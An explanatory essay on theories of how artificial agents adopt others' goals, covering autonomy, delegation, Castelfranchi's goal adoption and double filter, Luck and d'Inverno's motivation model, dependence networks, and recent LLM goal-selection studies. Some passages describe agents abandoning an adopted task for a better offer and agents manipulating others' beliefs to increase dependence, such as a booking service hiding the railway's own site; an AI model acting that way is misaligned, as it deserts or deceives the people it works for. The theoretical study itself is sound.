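# How artificial agents take on other people's goals: models of social action, autonomy and delegation

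## Basic ideas of goals, social action and autonomy

An artificial agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to produce some result. Often the result matters to someone else, as when a person wants a flight changed, a report written or a parcel moved across a warehouse. Researchers in multi-agent systems (the study of programs that share an environment with other programs and with people), cognitive science and decision theory have tried to explain how one agent comes to work for another's goal. Their theories differ but use many of the same terms, most of which a small example can introduce.

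Ana has a meeting in Milan on Friday, so she asks a software agent to book her a seat on the 7:10 train. A few minutes later, a ticket arrives in her inbox. Ana is the principal, the person for whom another acts, and the software is the helper. Quite different kinds of software could have produced the ticket.

The simplest is a rule-based script. It scans messages for the word "book" and a departure time, copies the time into the railway's order form and submits the form. The script does not represent Ana being in Milan, or even Ana having a ticket. If the form returns an error, the script stops unless another rule makes it resubmit the form. This behaviour is automatic, meaning that a stimulus or a rule triggers it without the system representing or weighing a goal.

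A more capable program stores a description of the result (Ana holds a seat on Friday's 7:10 to Milan) and keeps working until that description is true. If the railway's website is down, it tries a ticket reseller, and if one payment card fails, it tries the other. The program pursues a goal, but the goal came with the request, and the program has no step where it could refuse the request.

Designers can also build an agent that does have such a step. It treats Ana's message as evidence about what she wants, and compares her request with its other goals, such as keeping to her employer's limit on fares or meeting a colleague's claim on the same travel budget. Then it either adopts her goal or doesn't. The ticket would usually be the same whichever of these systems bought it. The systems behave differently when the 7:10 has no seats left, or when somebody asks for something they shouldn't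 have.

### Beliefs, goals, intentions and plans

A belief is anything an agent takes to be true, rightly or wrongly, such as that the 7:10 train runs on Fridays. A goal is a state of the world that an agent's behaviour is organised to bring about. A plan is a sequence of actions for reaching a goal, often with gaps, such as opening the booking site, choosing a seat and paying somehow. An intention is a goal or plan that the agent has committed to, so that it stops asking whether to pursue it and starts working out how. Ana may want both to sleep late on Friday and to be on time in Milan, but given what she believes about trains, she cannot sensibly intend both.

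The belief-desire-intention model, which AI researchers developed from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning in the 1980s, turns these notions into a repeated cycle. Desires are the states an agent would like to see, and they may conflict. On each pass, the agent updates its beliefs with what it has just perceived, lists the desires it could now act on, discards those that conflict with its existing intentions, commits to one of the rest, chooses a plan for it and carries out the next step. It also checks whether any intention has succeeded, become impossible or no longer serves a purpose. How often it checks affects how well it performs. An agent that reconsiders its intentions at every step may still be comparing fares when the train leaves, while one that never reconsiders them will buy a seat even if the train has been cancelled.

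The model leaves out where a desire comes from, which matters a great deal here. The cycle runs the same way whether the desire for a seat on the 7:10 arose in the agent or came from Ana's message.

### Automatic and autonomous systems

Much of the argument about autonomy concerns that origin. Emmeche (2001), in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, explained that the word joins the Greek for "self" and "law", and that its opposite is "heteronomous", which means under external control. On this reading, an automatic system steers itself, but by laws that somebody else built into it. A thermostat, for example, holds a room at 20 degrees because someone else chose that temperature. An autonomous system also makes the laws by which it steers. Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, found this idea of "self-law making" in biology, philosophy, ethics and law, and complained that robotics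 and AI used the word so loosely that other terms better expressed any distinction it made.

The roboticist Luc Steels drew on biology in *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?* (1995), where he related an agent's intelligence to whether its behaviour contributes to its own maintenance. He also held that behaviour becomes more intelligent as the agent becomes able to create and use representations. *The Origins of Intelligence in Artificial Systems* (1995) describes his laboratory's robots, small vehicles of Lego and electronics that recharged themselves by sliding into a charging station. Each had a battery, a microprocessor, about a dozen sensors and two motors. If self-maintenance is applied as a strict standard, Ana's booking software is a poor candidate for an intelligent autonomous agent, however cleverly it books, because buying her ticket does nothing to keep the software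 running.

A system can keep itself going without making its own laws, though. Emmeche describes Elmer and Elsie, two mechanical tortoises that the physiologist W. Grey Walter wrote about in 1950. Each had a light sensor, a touch sensor and two miniature radio tubes that served as nerve cells. With a full battery, a tortoise crawled towards a distant light and turned away when the light grew too bright. As the battery ran low, the machine became less sensitive, so the bright light in its hutch stopped repelling it and it returned to the charger. This looks like self-maintenance, but Walter's wiring fixed how the machine would respond at every stage. The tortoises are therefore automatic if judged by the origin of their laws, although by Steels's standard they have at least made a start towards autonomy.

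Other writers have used the word in a weaker or different sense. Maes (1994), in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, called a system autonomous if it inhabits a dynamic, unpredictable environment and tries to satisfy goals or motivations there. This definition doesn't specify who supplied the goals. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) traced the broadest engineering usage, in which research on "autonomous systems" is more or less the same as building robots. The biologists Maturana and Varela gave a much stricter definition, in which an autonomous system subordinates all its changes to maintaining its own organisation. Emmeche notes that many of the "autonomous agents" of robotics would not meet this definition.

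More recent authors have not settled the matter. Bächle (2023), in *The age of machine autonomy*, separates automatic systems that react to a threshold, automated systems that follow detailed prewritten rules, and autonomous systems that find patterns in unfamiliar data and adapt to situations nobody specified. This classification is based on how a system arrives at its behaviour, so a program could be autonomous even if all its goals came from Ana. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, instead reserves one kind of autonomy for machines with self-generated goals, but suggests that a different class of autonomous AI system is arguably the more pressing concern.

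Calling Ana's software autonomous could mean that nobody directs it during the booking, that it keeps working when the website changes, or that its goals are its own. Only the third meaning is in any tension with working for Ana. People who argue about whether helpers should be autonomous often mean different things by the word.

### From interference to social action

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi thought that any account of helping had to start from the fact that agents do not act alone. His *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, a 1997 conference paper followed by a journal article in 1998, starts with individual agents in a common world and explains how social behaviour emerges from what each of them does and thinks.

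The simplest case is interference, in which one agent's action makes another's goal easier or harder to reach, whether or not either of them notices. A stranger who buys the last window seat hinders Ana, who wanted one. Interference can also help, as when a pedestrian presses the button at a crossing and the person behind her gets a green light without having to press it. *Social Action in Socially Situated Agents* (Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis, 2019) describes two systems that pursue their own goals in a shared world, where the presence of one can be enough to interfere with how the other reaches its goals.

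Guerra-Hernández (2025), in *Sistemas Multi-Agente*, classifies antagonistic encounters, where agents have incompatible goals, by whether the agents have enough ability and resources. If both sides have enough of both, as in a chess match, the encounter is pure individual competition. If resources are short, as when two travellers want the same seat, it is a conflict over resources. If individuals lack the ability to pursue their goals alone, the competition or conflict becomes collective.

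Interference has a close relative in dependence, which is needing another agent's action or resources to reach a goal. d'Inverno and Luck, in *Sociological Agents for Effective Social Action*, showed how an agent might work out both from its own plans. For any plan, it can list the cooperating agents, who must themselves perform some of the actions, and the affected agents, who are already using something that the plan requires. Suppose Ana's software needs a company payment card that a colleague's software is using. The railway has to cooperate, and the colleague is affected. The software could try to persuade the colleague to share or release the card, take it without permission, or look for another card or another plan. d'Inverno and Luck call a plan that affects the fewest other agents a "least-fuss" plan. (Nothing in the arithmetic rules out taking the card. The calculation only shows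 who would be affected.)

Agents that interfere with each other have reason to coordinate, that is, to adjust what they do to what others do. Castelfranchi distinguished several kinds of coordination. Suppose Ana and another passenger, both carrying suitcases, meet in the aisle of a train. Ana's coordination is reactive if she steps aside when the cases bump, and anticipatory if she sees him coming and waits by the door. It is unilateral if he is looking at his phone and only she adjusts, and bilateral if they both make room. It is selfish if she does it to protect her shins, and collaborative if she does it to help him catch a connection.

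Ana could do all of this without thinking about anyone's mind, just as she could wait by the door for a runaway luggage trolley. Weak social action begins when an agent acts on beliefs about another agent's mind. Ana sees a man fold his newspaper and glance at the door, concludes that he means to get off, and goes to stand near his seat. She sends him no message and doesn't want to change what he does. Castelfranchi objected to colleagues who confused social action with communication or collective action. Ana's behaviour shows the difference, because it is social even though nobody has communicated on purpose and there is no group.

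In strong social action, an agent's goal includes what another agent thinks or does. When Ana asks a man to lift her suitcase down from the rack, she wants him to act, so she has to give him a reason to. Strong social action need not be friendly. A poker player who wants her opponent to believe she holds an ace also has a goal about another agent's mind.

The boundary between anticipatory coordination and weak social action is harder to apply than it sounds. Suppose a station robot has learned from thousands of recordings that people who fold newspapers tend to stand up shortly afterwards. It might wait in the same place as Ana. Whether its behaviour counts as social depends on whether it has a belief about the person's intention or only predicts how their body will move. Watching the robot wait won't show which is true, so applying Castelfranchi's classification to a real system requires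 some evidence about what goes on inside it.

He emphasised individual social action and the individual social mind because he held that they are the foundation of cooperation, competition, groups and organisations, and that no theory can connect what a group does to what its members do without including them. For this reason he criticised accounts that treat an organisation as a "shared mind". He also wanted the theory to go beyond minds and include the ways people and programs depend on one another, which none of them may have noticed or agreed to. For example, Ana depends on a train driver turning up for the early shift, though she has probably never thought about him.

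### Delegation and goal adoption

Ana's message to the software is strong social action if she takes the software to have something like a mind, because she wants it to act and to do so at her request. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) defines the two halves of such an exchange. In delegation, an agent needs or likes another agent's action and includes it in its own plan. In goal adoption, an agent has a goal because, and for as long as, another agent has it.

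The words "for as long as" distinguish adopting a goal from happening to share it. Suppose the Friday meeting falls through and Ana no longer wants to travel. A helper that had adopted her goal would drop it. A sales program whose goal was to fill seats on the 7:10 would keep trying to sell her the ticket, even though its goal and hers had coincided an hour earlier.

Delegation and adoption can each occur without the other. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow either to exist in only one party's mind, and they also allow delegation to something that has no mind. Ana can therefore delegate to the bare script. It contains no representation of a goal, so it has adopted nothing under the definition above, but she still gets her ticket.

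Researchers in the 1990s had practical reasons to want such definitions. Most multi-agent systems then worked by allocating tasks. One program issued a request or an announcement, and another answered with a bid or a commitment. d'Inverno and Luck credit Castelfranchi and his colleague Rosaria Conte with observing that work on task allocation typically began by assuming a common problem or goal. Such work therefore didn't explain why a separate agent should take up the task.

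Falcone and Castelfranchi also thought that the field had misjudged what people would want agents for. They expected agents to be useful mainly where the user lacks the local and current knowledge, the expertise or the speed to do the job at all, and less for relieving people of boring chores. Such a user cannot specify every action in advance or supervise each one, and often has to give the helper a goal and let it choose the means, which they called open delegation.

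The script, the program that pursues whatever goal it receives, and the agent that first decides whether to take the goal on can all deliver Ana the same ticket, but it is far from obvious that all three have acted on her behalf. What must be true of an agent, or of its relation to a person, for it to act on that person's behalf?

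## The view that autonomy means making one's own goals

In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, the computer scientists Luck and d'Inverno (1995) treated anything that serves a person's purpose as that person's agent. A cup that holds Anne's coffee is therefore Anne's agent. Luck and d'Inverno emphasized a dictionary sense of "agent" that they had seen other researchers leave out, "one who acts for another". Those researchers had quoted only the first sense, one who exerts power or produces an effect. To be autonomous, an agent must also generate its own goals, which a cup can't do.

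Luck and d'Inverno used "adoption" in a much wider sense than Falcone and Castelfranchi did. They wrote that the cup has "adopted" Anne's goal of storing coffee, but explained that the cup only satisfies a goal and does not actually possess one.

### What each level adds

In *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, Luck and d'Inverno (1998) defined four levels of things in the world. An entity is anything with attributes, such as being blue or made of china. An object is an entity that also has capabilities, meaning actions it can take part in. An agent is an object with at least one goal, and an autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation. They wrote these definitions in Z, a notation for specifying software with sets. Each level after the first adds the condition that one more set, such as the set of goals, is not empty.

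The same robot can be an object, an agent or an autonomous agent. Without a power supply it is an object, because it can only hold things up or weigh them down. With power but no goal it is still an object, because it could only wave its arms at random. Once it has the goal of riveting panels onto a hull, it is an agent, even if that goal is only implicit in its design. It becomes autonomous if it also has motivations such as achievement (getting panels riveted), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). When its battery runs low, an autonomous robot can replace the goal of riveting with the goal of recharging.

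Unlike goals, motivations don't describe a state of the world. Greed is a motivation, and robbing a bank is a goal that greed might produce. Greed gives a reason for the robbery, while the goal specifies what has to be done.

Luck and d'Inverno needed motivations because their definition of an agent led to a regress. If the cup is an agent because it serves Anne's goal, and Anne is an agent because she serves somebody else's, the definition never explains where the goal began. *Engagement and Cooperation in Motivated Agent Modelling* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1996) gives the example of a reader who uses a terminal to run a program that searches a database for a library book. The reader must have generated the goal, which the terminal, the program and the database each received from whatever used them. D'Inverno and Luck later wrote that the agent at the head of such a chain has to be autonomous.

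The argument shows that a chain of helpers needs an autonomous agent at its start, but not that any of the helpers must be autonomous. Ana generated the goal of being in Milan on Friday, so her booking software can have no more autonomy than a cup and still act for her.

### How an agent generates a goal

Luck and d'Inverno represented a motivation as ⟨m, v, b⟩, where m is the kind of motivation, v is a number for its strength, and b is "true" if the strength is fixed and "false" if it can vary. A robot's hunger might be ⟨hunger, 0.8, false⟩ late in a shift and ⟨hunger, 0.1, false⟩ after recharging. A designer can require a motivation to pass a threshold before it affects behaviour, or let the strongest motivation control the agent.

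The agent also has a store of known goals, and it can pursue only goals from this store. To choose among them, it applies a function that takes its motivations, its current goals and a candidate set of new goals, and returns a number for how much satisfying the new set would benefit its motivations. It then looks for a set G such that

effect(G) ≥ effect(H) for every set H of goals in the store

and adds G to its current goals. A second function scores the removal of goals, and the agent destroys whichever set it would benefit most from losing. Because both functions take current goals into account, a goal can score badly if it conflicts with something the agent is already doing.

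Luck and d'Inverno did not specify how to calculate the scores because they wanted the model to be abstract enough for a designer to fit a particular mechanism into it. This is reasonable for a specification, but most of the psychology is in the function they left undefined.

Read strictly, the 1998 definitions also don't allow anything to generate its first goal. The rule for generating goals applies only to autonomous agents, which by definition already have at least one goal. On this reading, a robot with motivations but no current goals counts as a neutral object, like an unused cup. This is an odd gap in a theory about where goals begin, though dropping one condition would repair it.

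### Getting a cup, or a colleague, to help

How Anne gets help depends on what she wants help from. If she wants tea and there is an unused cup in the office she shares with Bill, she just pours her tea into it. Luck and d'Inverno described this as turning an object into an agent by attaching her goal to it. When she has finished and nobody else is using the cup, it goes back to being an object.

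Suppose instead that Anne is using the cup as a paperweight when Bill wants tea. He can try to share it, but he would have to drink from it while it stays on the desk. Sharing would work better if he wanted a vase, since the cup can hold flowers while weighing down papers. He can also persuade Anne to release the cup, or take it and risk a quarrel. Bill has to think about Anne's goals as well as the cup's usefulness, because she has a say in what happens to it.

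If Anne wants Bill himself to help her move a table, she has to negotiate with him or persuade him, because he is autonomous and may refuse. Luck and d'Inverno called it cooperation when one autonomous agent takes on another's goal, and engagement when an agent uses something that isn't autonomous. A secretary cooperates because, unlike a computer terminal, she can withdraw her help at any point. But a person can also be used without cooperating. In one example from the 1998 paper, Anne incapacitates Bill and lays him by the door to keep out the draught, so he serves her goal as a cup would, without having agreed to it.

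Under the formal rule, a willing Bill may adopt a set of goals only if no other set in his store would have a greater motivational effect. Luck and d'Inverno had already stated the same condition in *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (1995).

In an example with invented numbers, Bill can pursue one goal at a time. Finishing his report is worth 5 to him. Helping Anne move the table is worth 3, or 7 if she will return the favour. Attempting both jobs at once is worth 0 because he would finish neither. Without the favour, the report is worth more than helping, so the rule forbids him to adopt Anne's goal. With the favour, none of his other goals is worth more than helping, so he may adopt hers. He could also adopt it if the two were worth the same, because the rule forbids adopting a goal only when an alternative is strictly better. Anne therefore has to make helping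 worth at least 2 more to him.

The assumption that Bill can do only one thing at a time matters. If he had time for both jobs and their values added up, the two together would be worth 12. Since 12 is more than 7, the rule would forbid him to adopt Anne's goal by itself, although he could easily help her. He would have to take on the report first, or both goals together. This is probably a slip in the formula, which compares whole sets of goals when it is meant to test whether Bill would have to give up something better to help Anne.

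Luck and d'Inverno described a weaker test in 1996, in which an adopted goal only needs a positive motivational effect. Under that test, Bill could help Anne for 3 without getting a favour in return.

Now suppose Bill agreed to help when helping was worth 7 to him, and he is holding one end of the table when Anne says she can't return the favour after all. Helping is worth 3 again, so he would gain 2 by switching to the report. According to the prose of the 1998 paper, an agent may drop an adopted goal if that is the most beneficial course, so Bill may put the table down. If the favour still stood, he would lose 2 by switching and should carry on. But the formal rule for dropping adopted goals leaves out this comparison and requires only that Bill has the goal, so he could walk off even when helping was worth 7. The general rule for destroying goals does include the comparison, which suggests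 that Luck and d'Inverno omitted it here by oversight.

A more important difference from Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition is that nothing in the rules makes Bill's goal depend on Anne's after he has adopted it. If Anne decides that the table is fine where it is, she and Bill are no longer cooperating, because cooperation requires both of them to have the goal. But Bill keeps his goal until he finds it beneficial to destroy it, so he may go on pushing the table. A booking agent built to these rules might still try to get Ana to Milan after the meeting was cancelled.

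### Cups, robots and self-interest

Luck and d'Inverno found it useful to call a cup an agent, though doing so sounds like a good reason to reject their framework. In their example, a waiter finds a half-full cup of lemon tea on a café table. He leaves it if he thinks it is storing tea for a customer, and clears it away if he thinks it serves nobody. If he sees the cup as someone's agent, he knows whose plans he would disturb by taking it. Luck and d'Inverno made the same point about a colleague's pencil, and added that "robot" could replace "pencil" without changing the relationships. Anyone who wants to use the pencil or the robot has to negotiate with the person it serves.

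This is a good reply to the question of whom to ask, but it is less helpful to someone deciding what to trust with a job. The framework classes the rule-based script that books Ana's train, the program that tries a reseller when the railway's website is down, and the cup all as non-autonomous agents. Luck and d'Inverno did describe perception and action selection in more detailed parts of their specification, where a cup's set of perceptions is empty and a robot's need not be. But their main distinction between agents does not capture whether the helper can cope when something goes wrong, which is the difference Ana would notice first.

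It is also doubtful that people adopt a goal only when no alternative would serve them better. Bill might help Anne because she asked first, or because he said yes last week and doesn't want to let her down. A defender of the rule can reply that friendship and reliability are motivations too, and that they raise the value of helping. That may be so, but the rule can't predict what Bill will do without an independent way to measure his motivations. If we choose their values after seeing what he does, we can make the rule fit any behaviour.

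The rule is also hard to carry out. With 20 goals in his store, Bill has over a million possible sets to compare, and with 30 he has over a billion. A real agent would have to consider only a few sets and accept one that seemed good enough, which is closer to the 1996 test.

The greater worry for a helper is that the rule includes no commitment. Bill may accept Anne's goal when it is worth 7 and abandon it a minute later for something worth 8. Intentions in the belief-desire-intention model are meant to prevent this constant reconsideration. Bill can also hold only goals that are already in his store, and neither the 1995 nor the 1998 rules include an operation for adding one. He would need some further mechanism to handle an unfamiliar request.

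### Where the motivations come from

Luck and d'Inverno began their 1998 paper with Steels's idea that most robots are automatic but not autonomous, because they remain under their designers' control. Yet they treated an agent's motivations as innate, which in a robot means that a designer put them there. Grey Walter, for example, wired his robot tortoises to have something very like hunger.

In a later chapter, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe accepted much of this. They argued that nobody can control an autonomous agent's goals from outside, because generating its own goals is what makes it autonomous. But a designer can build in motivations that guide what it does, which makes the control "on-board". They also thought that an autonomous agent could generate the goal of giving up its autonomy to a supervisor, if that was in its interest.

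A built-in motivation may still belong to the agent, since people don't choose their hunger either. A motivated robot differs from the cup because nobody has to give it a new goal each time its battery runs down. But it isn't independent of whoever set its motivations. Suppose a designer gives Ana's booking agent one motivation, pleasing Ana, and fixes its strength so high that her requests always take priority. The agent is autonomous by Luck and d'Inverno's definition, because it generates and adopts goals by the rules above, but it does whatever Ana asks. Its right to refuse makes no practical difference, and she never has to persuade it.

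A helper that generates its own goals could obey Ana completely or desert her for a better offer, depending on its motivations. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe themselves warned that autonomy in the strong sense could be very dangerous in the control of tanks or missiles, and that other forms of control might suit safety-critical systems better.

Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, objected to treating autonomy as a property of the whole agent. He classified Luck and d'Inverno's version as global, absolute and nonsocial, meaning that it applies to the entire agent, has no degrees and requires no second agent. He pointed out that nobody seriously denies that people have some autonomy, even though they do not control all their actions or internal states. He proposed asking whether an agent is autonomous with regard to one attribute, such as its movement between computers.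 His test program travelled around a network of Linux machines and collected the names of logged-in users. It used a fixed procedure to select a way of travelling, then made a random choice that could confirm the selection, replace it or end the run.

The random step was meant to protect the agent from outside command, but a dice roll hardly seems like self-government. His narrower version of the question is more useful. Ana's software might be free to choose the route and the ticket seller but not the destination, and Luck and d'Inverno's single yes-or-no test can't represent that difference.

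### Agents that choose their own goals

Researchers now use the term "autotelic" for agents that set their own goals and find it rewarding to pursue them. One such agent, described in *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), fits the 1990s framework surprisingly well. It is a small language model that learns to act in a text-based world where it can pick up objects, grow plants and feed animals. Its store held 25,000 goals, about 80% of them impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene without the water needed to grow plants.

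The agent's motivation is learning progress, which it measures as the size of the difference between its current and earlier estimates of its chance of reaching a goal. A goal whose success rate has risen from 20% to 50% scores 0.3, and so does one that has fallen from 50% to 20%, because forgetting is also a reason to practise. The agent then picks goals with probability proportional to their scores, with some random exploration. Among the tested methods that didn't use expert-made groups of goals, only this one reached at least 90% success in every category after 500,000 training episodes. A method that did use such groups learned faster. The agent organised its own training, but Gaven and colleagues supplied both the goals and the reason for preferring one to another.

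Nobody writes down a motivation for large commercial models in this way, so researchers have to infer one from behaviour. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models a memory and a way to message an operator, and told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model was run three times. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 started projects in all six of their runs. One o3 run designed a path-finding algorithm based on ants that mark bad routes, then wrote code to test it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 focused on its own nature in all three runs. Szeider thought the patterns probably came from training data and architecture.

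The prompt still gave the agent some direction, with a description of it as designed for "continuous exploration" and an instruction to choose what to explore. The models also ran with little randomness in their output, so three similar runs are weaker evidence of a stable preference than they might appear.

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. They gave five language models a text version of an alchemy game that 175 people had played, and ran each model 50 times. On every turn, the player chose one of six potions to brew, then picked two or four ingredients in order and learned whether the recipe had worked. After 144 free turns, there was a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones. Nobody had paid the human players to learn the recipes, so they largely chose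 for themselves what to try to learn.

People successfully brewed the potion they had chosen on 40% of their free turns and scored 64% when tested on the same six potions. They repeated the previous turn's potion 54% of the time, but over the whole game they spread their choices almost evenly, with an average entropy of 1.67 out of a maximum of 1.79. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the free turns, but their scores dropped sharply in the test. They had tended to find a recipe that worked and keep making it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, succeeded less often than people.

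Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, scoring almost perfectly on the six familiar potions. It resembled people in how often it repeated a goal and how often it chose an easy one, though its choices were less evenly spread than theirs. Asking models to reason step by step improved their success but left GPT-5's and Qwen3's choice of goals largely unchanged. Molinaro and colleagues caution that newer models may behave differently and that a game with six potions is very different from real work.

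Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur also tended to choose whichever potion came first on the menu, but the human players did not. Luck and d'Inverno define a motivation as any desire or preference that can lead an agent to generate goals. A bias towards the top of a list can affect which goal a model chooses, but few people would call it a reason for choosing that goal. A program that picks its own goals therefore may not have motivations of the kind Luck and d'Inverno had in mind, and their definition does not distinguish such motivations from quirks of training.

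## The view that taking on another's goal is an individual decision

Bill helped Anne move her table because helping was worth more to him than finishing his report. This doesn't explain why Anne needed Bill, or how her wish came to guide his actions. Cristiano Castelfranchi and his colleagues in Rome, including Rosaria Conte and Rino Falcone, worked on both questions from the early 1990s. In his lecture *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) called it a "prodigy" that a system run by its own goals can import a goal from another such system and put its body, skills and resources at the other's disposal.

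In this view, each agent decides for itself whether to take on another's goal, based on what it believes about the other agent and what it already wants. Exchange, cooperation and whole organisations depend on many such decisions.

### Who depends on whom

Castelfranchi, Cesta and Miceli (1993), in *Foundations for interaction*, argued that a theory of how agents interact presupposes a theory of how they depend on one another. A later and more formal version, *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), starts by defining power. An agent has power over a task if it has the ability and resources to reach a goal through some action, in a given context and at a given time. Its degree of ability is the probability that it would succeed. The agent has the power if that probability is above a high threshold, and lacks it if the probability is below a lower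 one. If the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.3, for example, and Ana manages to buy a ticket on the railway's website nine times out of ten, she has the power to book. A colleague who manages it one time in five lacks that power, and the case of one who manages it half the time is undecided.

Objective dependence combines one agent's lack of power with another's power:

ObjDep(Ana, Bruno, τ) = LoPow(Ana, τ) and Pow(Bruno, τ)

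Here τ is the task, a pair of an action and its result. The relation holds whether or not Ana and Bruno know about it. Believed dependence requires only that Ana believes she can't do the task and Bruno can. If either belief is wrong, she looks for help she doesn't need or asks someone who can't give it.

The verbal definition in the 2022 paper is wider than the formula, because it also counts cases where the other agent's action is merely more convenient. Ana could book her own ticket, so she depends on her software under the verbal definition but not under the formula. The wider definition fits the way people use helpers, but it makes nearly everyone dependent on nearly everyone else for something. Falcone and Castelfranchi had distinguished the two kinds of dependence as "strong" and "weak".

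Dependence between two agents is reciprocal if they need each other for different goals, as when Ana needs a translation from Bruno and he needs her to check a budget. This leads to exchange, in which whoever receives help first has less reason to return it. Dependence is mutual if both agents need each other for the same goal. If Ana has the figures for a joint pitch to a client and Bruno has the text, neither can withhold their part without losing the pitch. Castelfranchi therefore thought that cheating in true cooperation is self-defeating. That is right as long as the goal needs every contribution. If nine members of a team of ten could finish the work alone, the tenth can do less and still benefit from the result.

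### Bargaining among three agents

Ana needs her slides for Friday translated into Italian, and she is good at checking budgets. Bruno, who works in the Milan office, translates well but needs someone to check his budget. Their colleague Chiara also checks budgets, and she needs a handout translated into Italian.

Ana can bargain with Bruno, and so can Chiara. Ana and Chiara have nothing to offer each other, since neither can translate. To measure each agent's position, *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* looks at every possible partner who can do what the agent needs and also needs something from it. In the simplest version, each such partner adds

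1 / (1 + p)

where p is the number of rivals who want that partner's help and have something to give in return. Ana has one possible partner, Bruno, and one rival for his time, so her score is 1/2. Chiara's is the same. Bruno has two possible partners and no rivals for either, so he scores 2. He can choose between them, or ask for more than a budget check.

The measure counts partners and rivals but doesn't reflect how badly anyone needs help. If Ana's slides are due tomorrow and Bruno's budget is due next month, Ana is in a worse position than Chiara, even though their scores are equal.

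Now suppose that Bruno wrongly thinks he can check the budget himself. The objective network is the same, but he sees no reason to trade. The paper's measure of real bargaining counts only partners who believe that they depend on the other side, so Ana and Chiara both drop to 0. A more generous offer won't help Ana, because Bruno doesn't think he needs what she is offering, so she would do better to point out a mistake in his sums.

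A different mistake would help Ana. If Bruno doesn't know that Chiara can check budgets, he thinks he depends on Ana alone. His score falls to 1, and Ana's rises to 1 if we count only the rivals whom Bruno would consider. Chiara can undo this by telling him what she can do, which would give her bargaining power without her learning anything new or acquiring any resource.

Ana may be the one who is mistaken, if her Italian is good enough for the slides and she just doesn't trust it. She then spends an afternoon on Bruno's budget in exchange for something she could have done herself. The 2022 paper treats a power that an agent doesn't know about as one it doesn't really have, because the agent will never decide to use it.

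Since beliefs matter this much, agents can gain by changing what others believe. The same paper describes how one agent can make another more dependent on it by taking away a resource, giving the other agent a new desire it can't satisfy alone, making competitors look less capable, or making itself look better. For example, a commercial booking service that kept the railway's own website out of Ana's search results would have made her more dependent without improving its service.

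*On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sichman and Demazeau, 2001) turns the idea of dependence into a procedure that a program can follow. Its agents are not benevolent, so none can assume that another will help. Each agent keeps a record of the others' goals, actions, resources and plans. It uses this to work out which agents it needs for a goal, and whether any of them needs it in return. It then repeats the calculation using the other agent's plans, to see whether that agent would reach the same conclusion. A partner that already sees the dependence is a better choice, because the agent has less to explain.

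In their example, a researcher wants to write two papers, one on social simulation and a more prestigious one on a multi-agent approach to it. Nobody in his laboratory can write the multi-agent section, so he chooses the social simulation paper. When two researchers who can write that section join the laboratory, he switches to the more prestigious paper and has to decide which of them to ask. Dependence thus affects which goals an agent pursues, as well as whom it asks for help.

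### Why an agent adopts a goal

Dependence gives Ana a reason to ask Bruno, but he needs a reason of his own to agree. Castelfranchi wrote the definition of goal adoption in logical notation:

Goal-adopt(x, y, p) = R-Goal(x, p, Bel(x, Goal(y, p)))

In words, x has the goal p relative to x's belief that y has the goal p. So x drops the goal when x stops believing that y has it, which may be some time after y has given it up. For example, a booking agent that hasn't heard that the meeting was cancelled will still buy the ticket.

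Castelfranchi placed two levels above the adopted goal. The first is the goal that the other agent should get what it wants, and the second is the motive for that goal. The motive may be altruistic, when the other's good is an end in itself, which he thought rare. It may be exchange, which he illustrated by quoting Adam Smith on the butcher, the brewer and the baker, who provide our dinner out of regard for their own interest. Or it may be a common goal for which each agent needs the other. He also allowed agents to adopt goals from orders and norms, provided they could disobey and had some motive for complying.

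Bruno might translate Ana's slides for any of these reasons, and the slides would look the same. His motive would show when circumstances changed. If he is translating only to get his budget checked, he has no reason to continue once Chiara has checked it. If he is doing it for the joint pitch, he will continue unless the client cancels. If he simply wants Ana to do well, neither event gives him a reason to stop.

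### The double filter

An agent that adopts other agents' goals needs a way to reject some of them, or it would do whatever it was last asked. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, proposed a "double filter". Other agents can influence the agent's goals only by trying to change its beliefs, and it checks each new belief before accepting it. A new belief then leads to a new goal only if the agent finds that the goal would serve one it already has.

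Suppose Ana's message reaches a booking agent built this way. The agent first decides whether to believe that Ana wants a seat on the 7:10. The tests include relevance and credibility, so a message from an unknown address might fail here. (Castelfranchi also listed "introspective competence", presumably so that nobody can change what the agent believes or wants just by telling it what it believes or wants.) If the agent accepts the belief, it looks for a goal of its own that the booking would serve, such as keeping Ana's travel in order. If it finds none, it doesn't act on her request, even though it believes she wants the seat.

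Promises and threats can affect goals, but not beliefs. Ana can get Bruno to translate her slides by promising to check his budget, provided he believes her. She can't get him to believe that the 7:10 train has free seats by offering him €50, because the money isn't evidence that it does. He might say he believes it, or agree to check the website, but he would still need a reason to think it true. Castelfranchi called this the "non negotiability of beliefs", or Pascal's law. Blaise Pascal argued that betting on God's existence is in a person's interest, but recognised that someone persuaded by the argument might still be unable to believe.

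The law is only roughly true of people, who often come to believe what suits them. For a program it is a design requirement, and a programmer could write an agent that violates it by marking a statement as true whenever somebody pays it. Such an agent's goals would also be unprotected, because anyone able to pay could make it believe that a new goal serves its existing ones, and so get it to adopt that goal.

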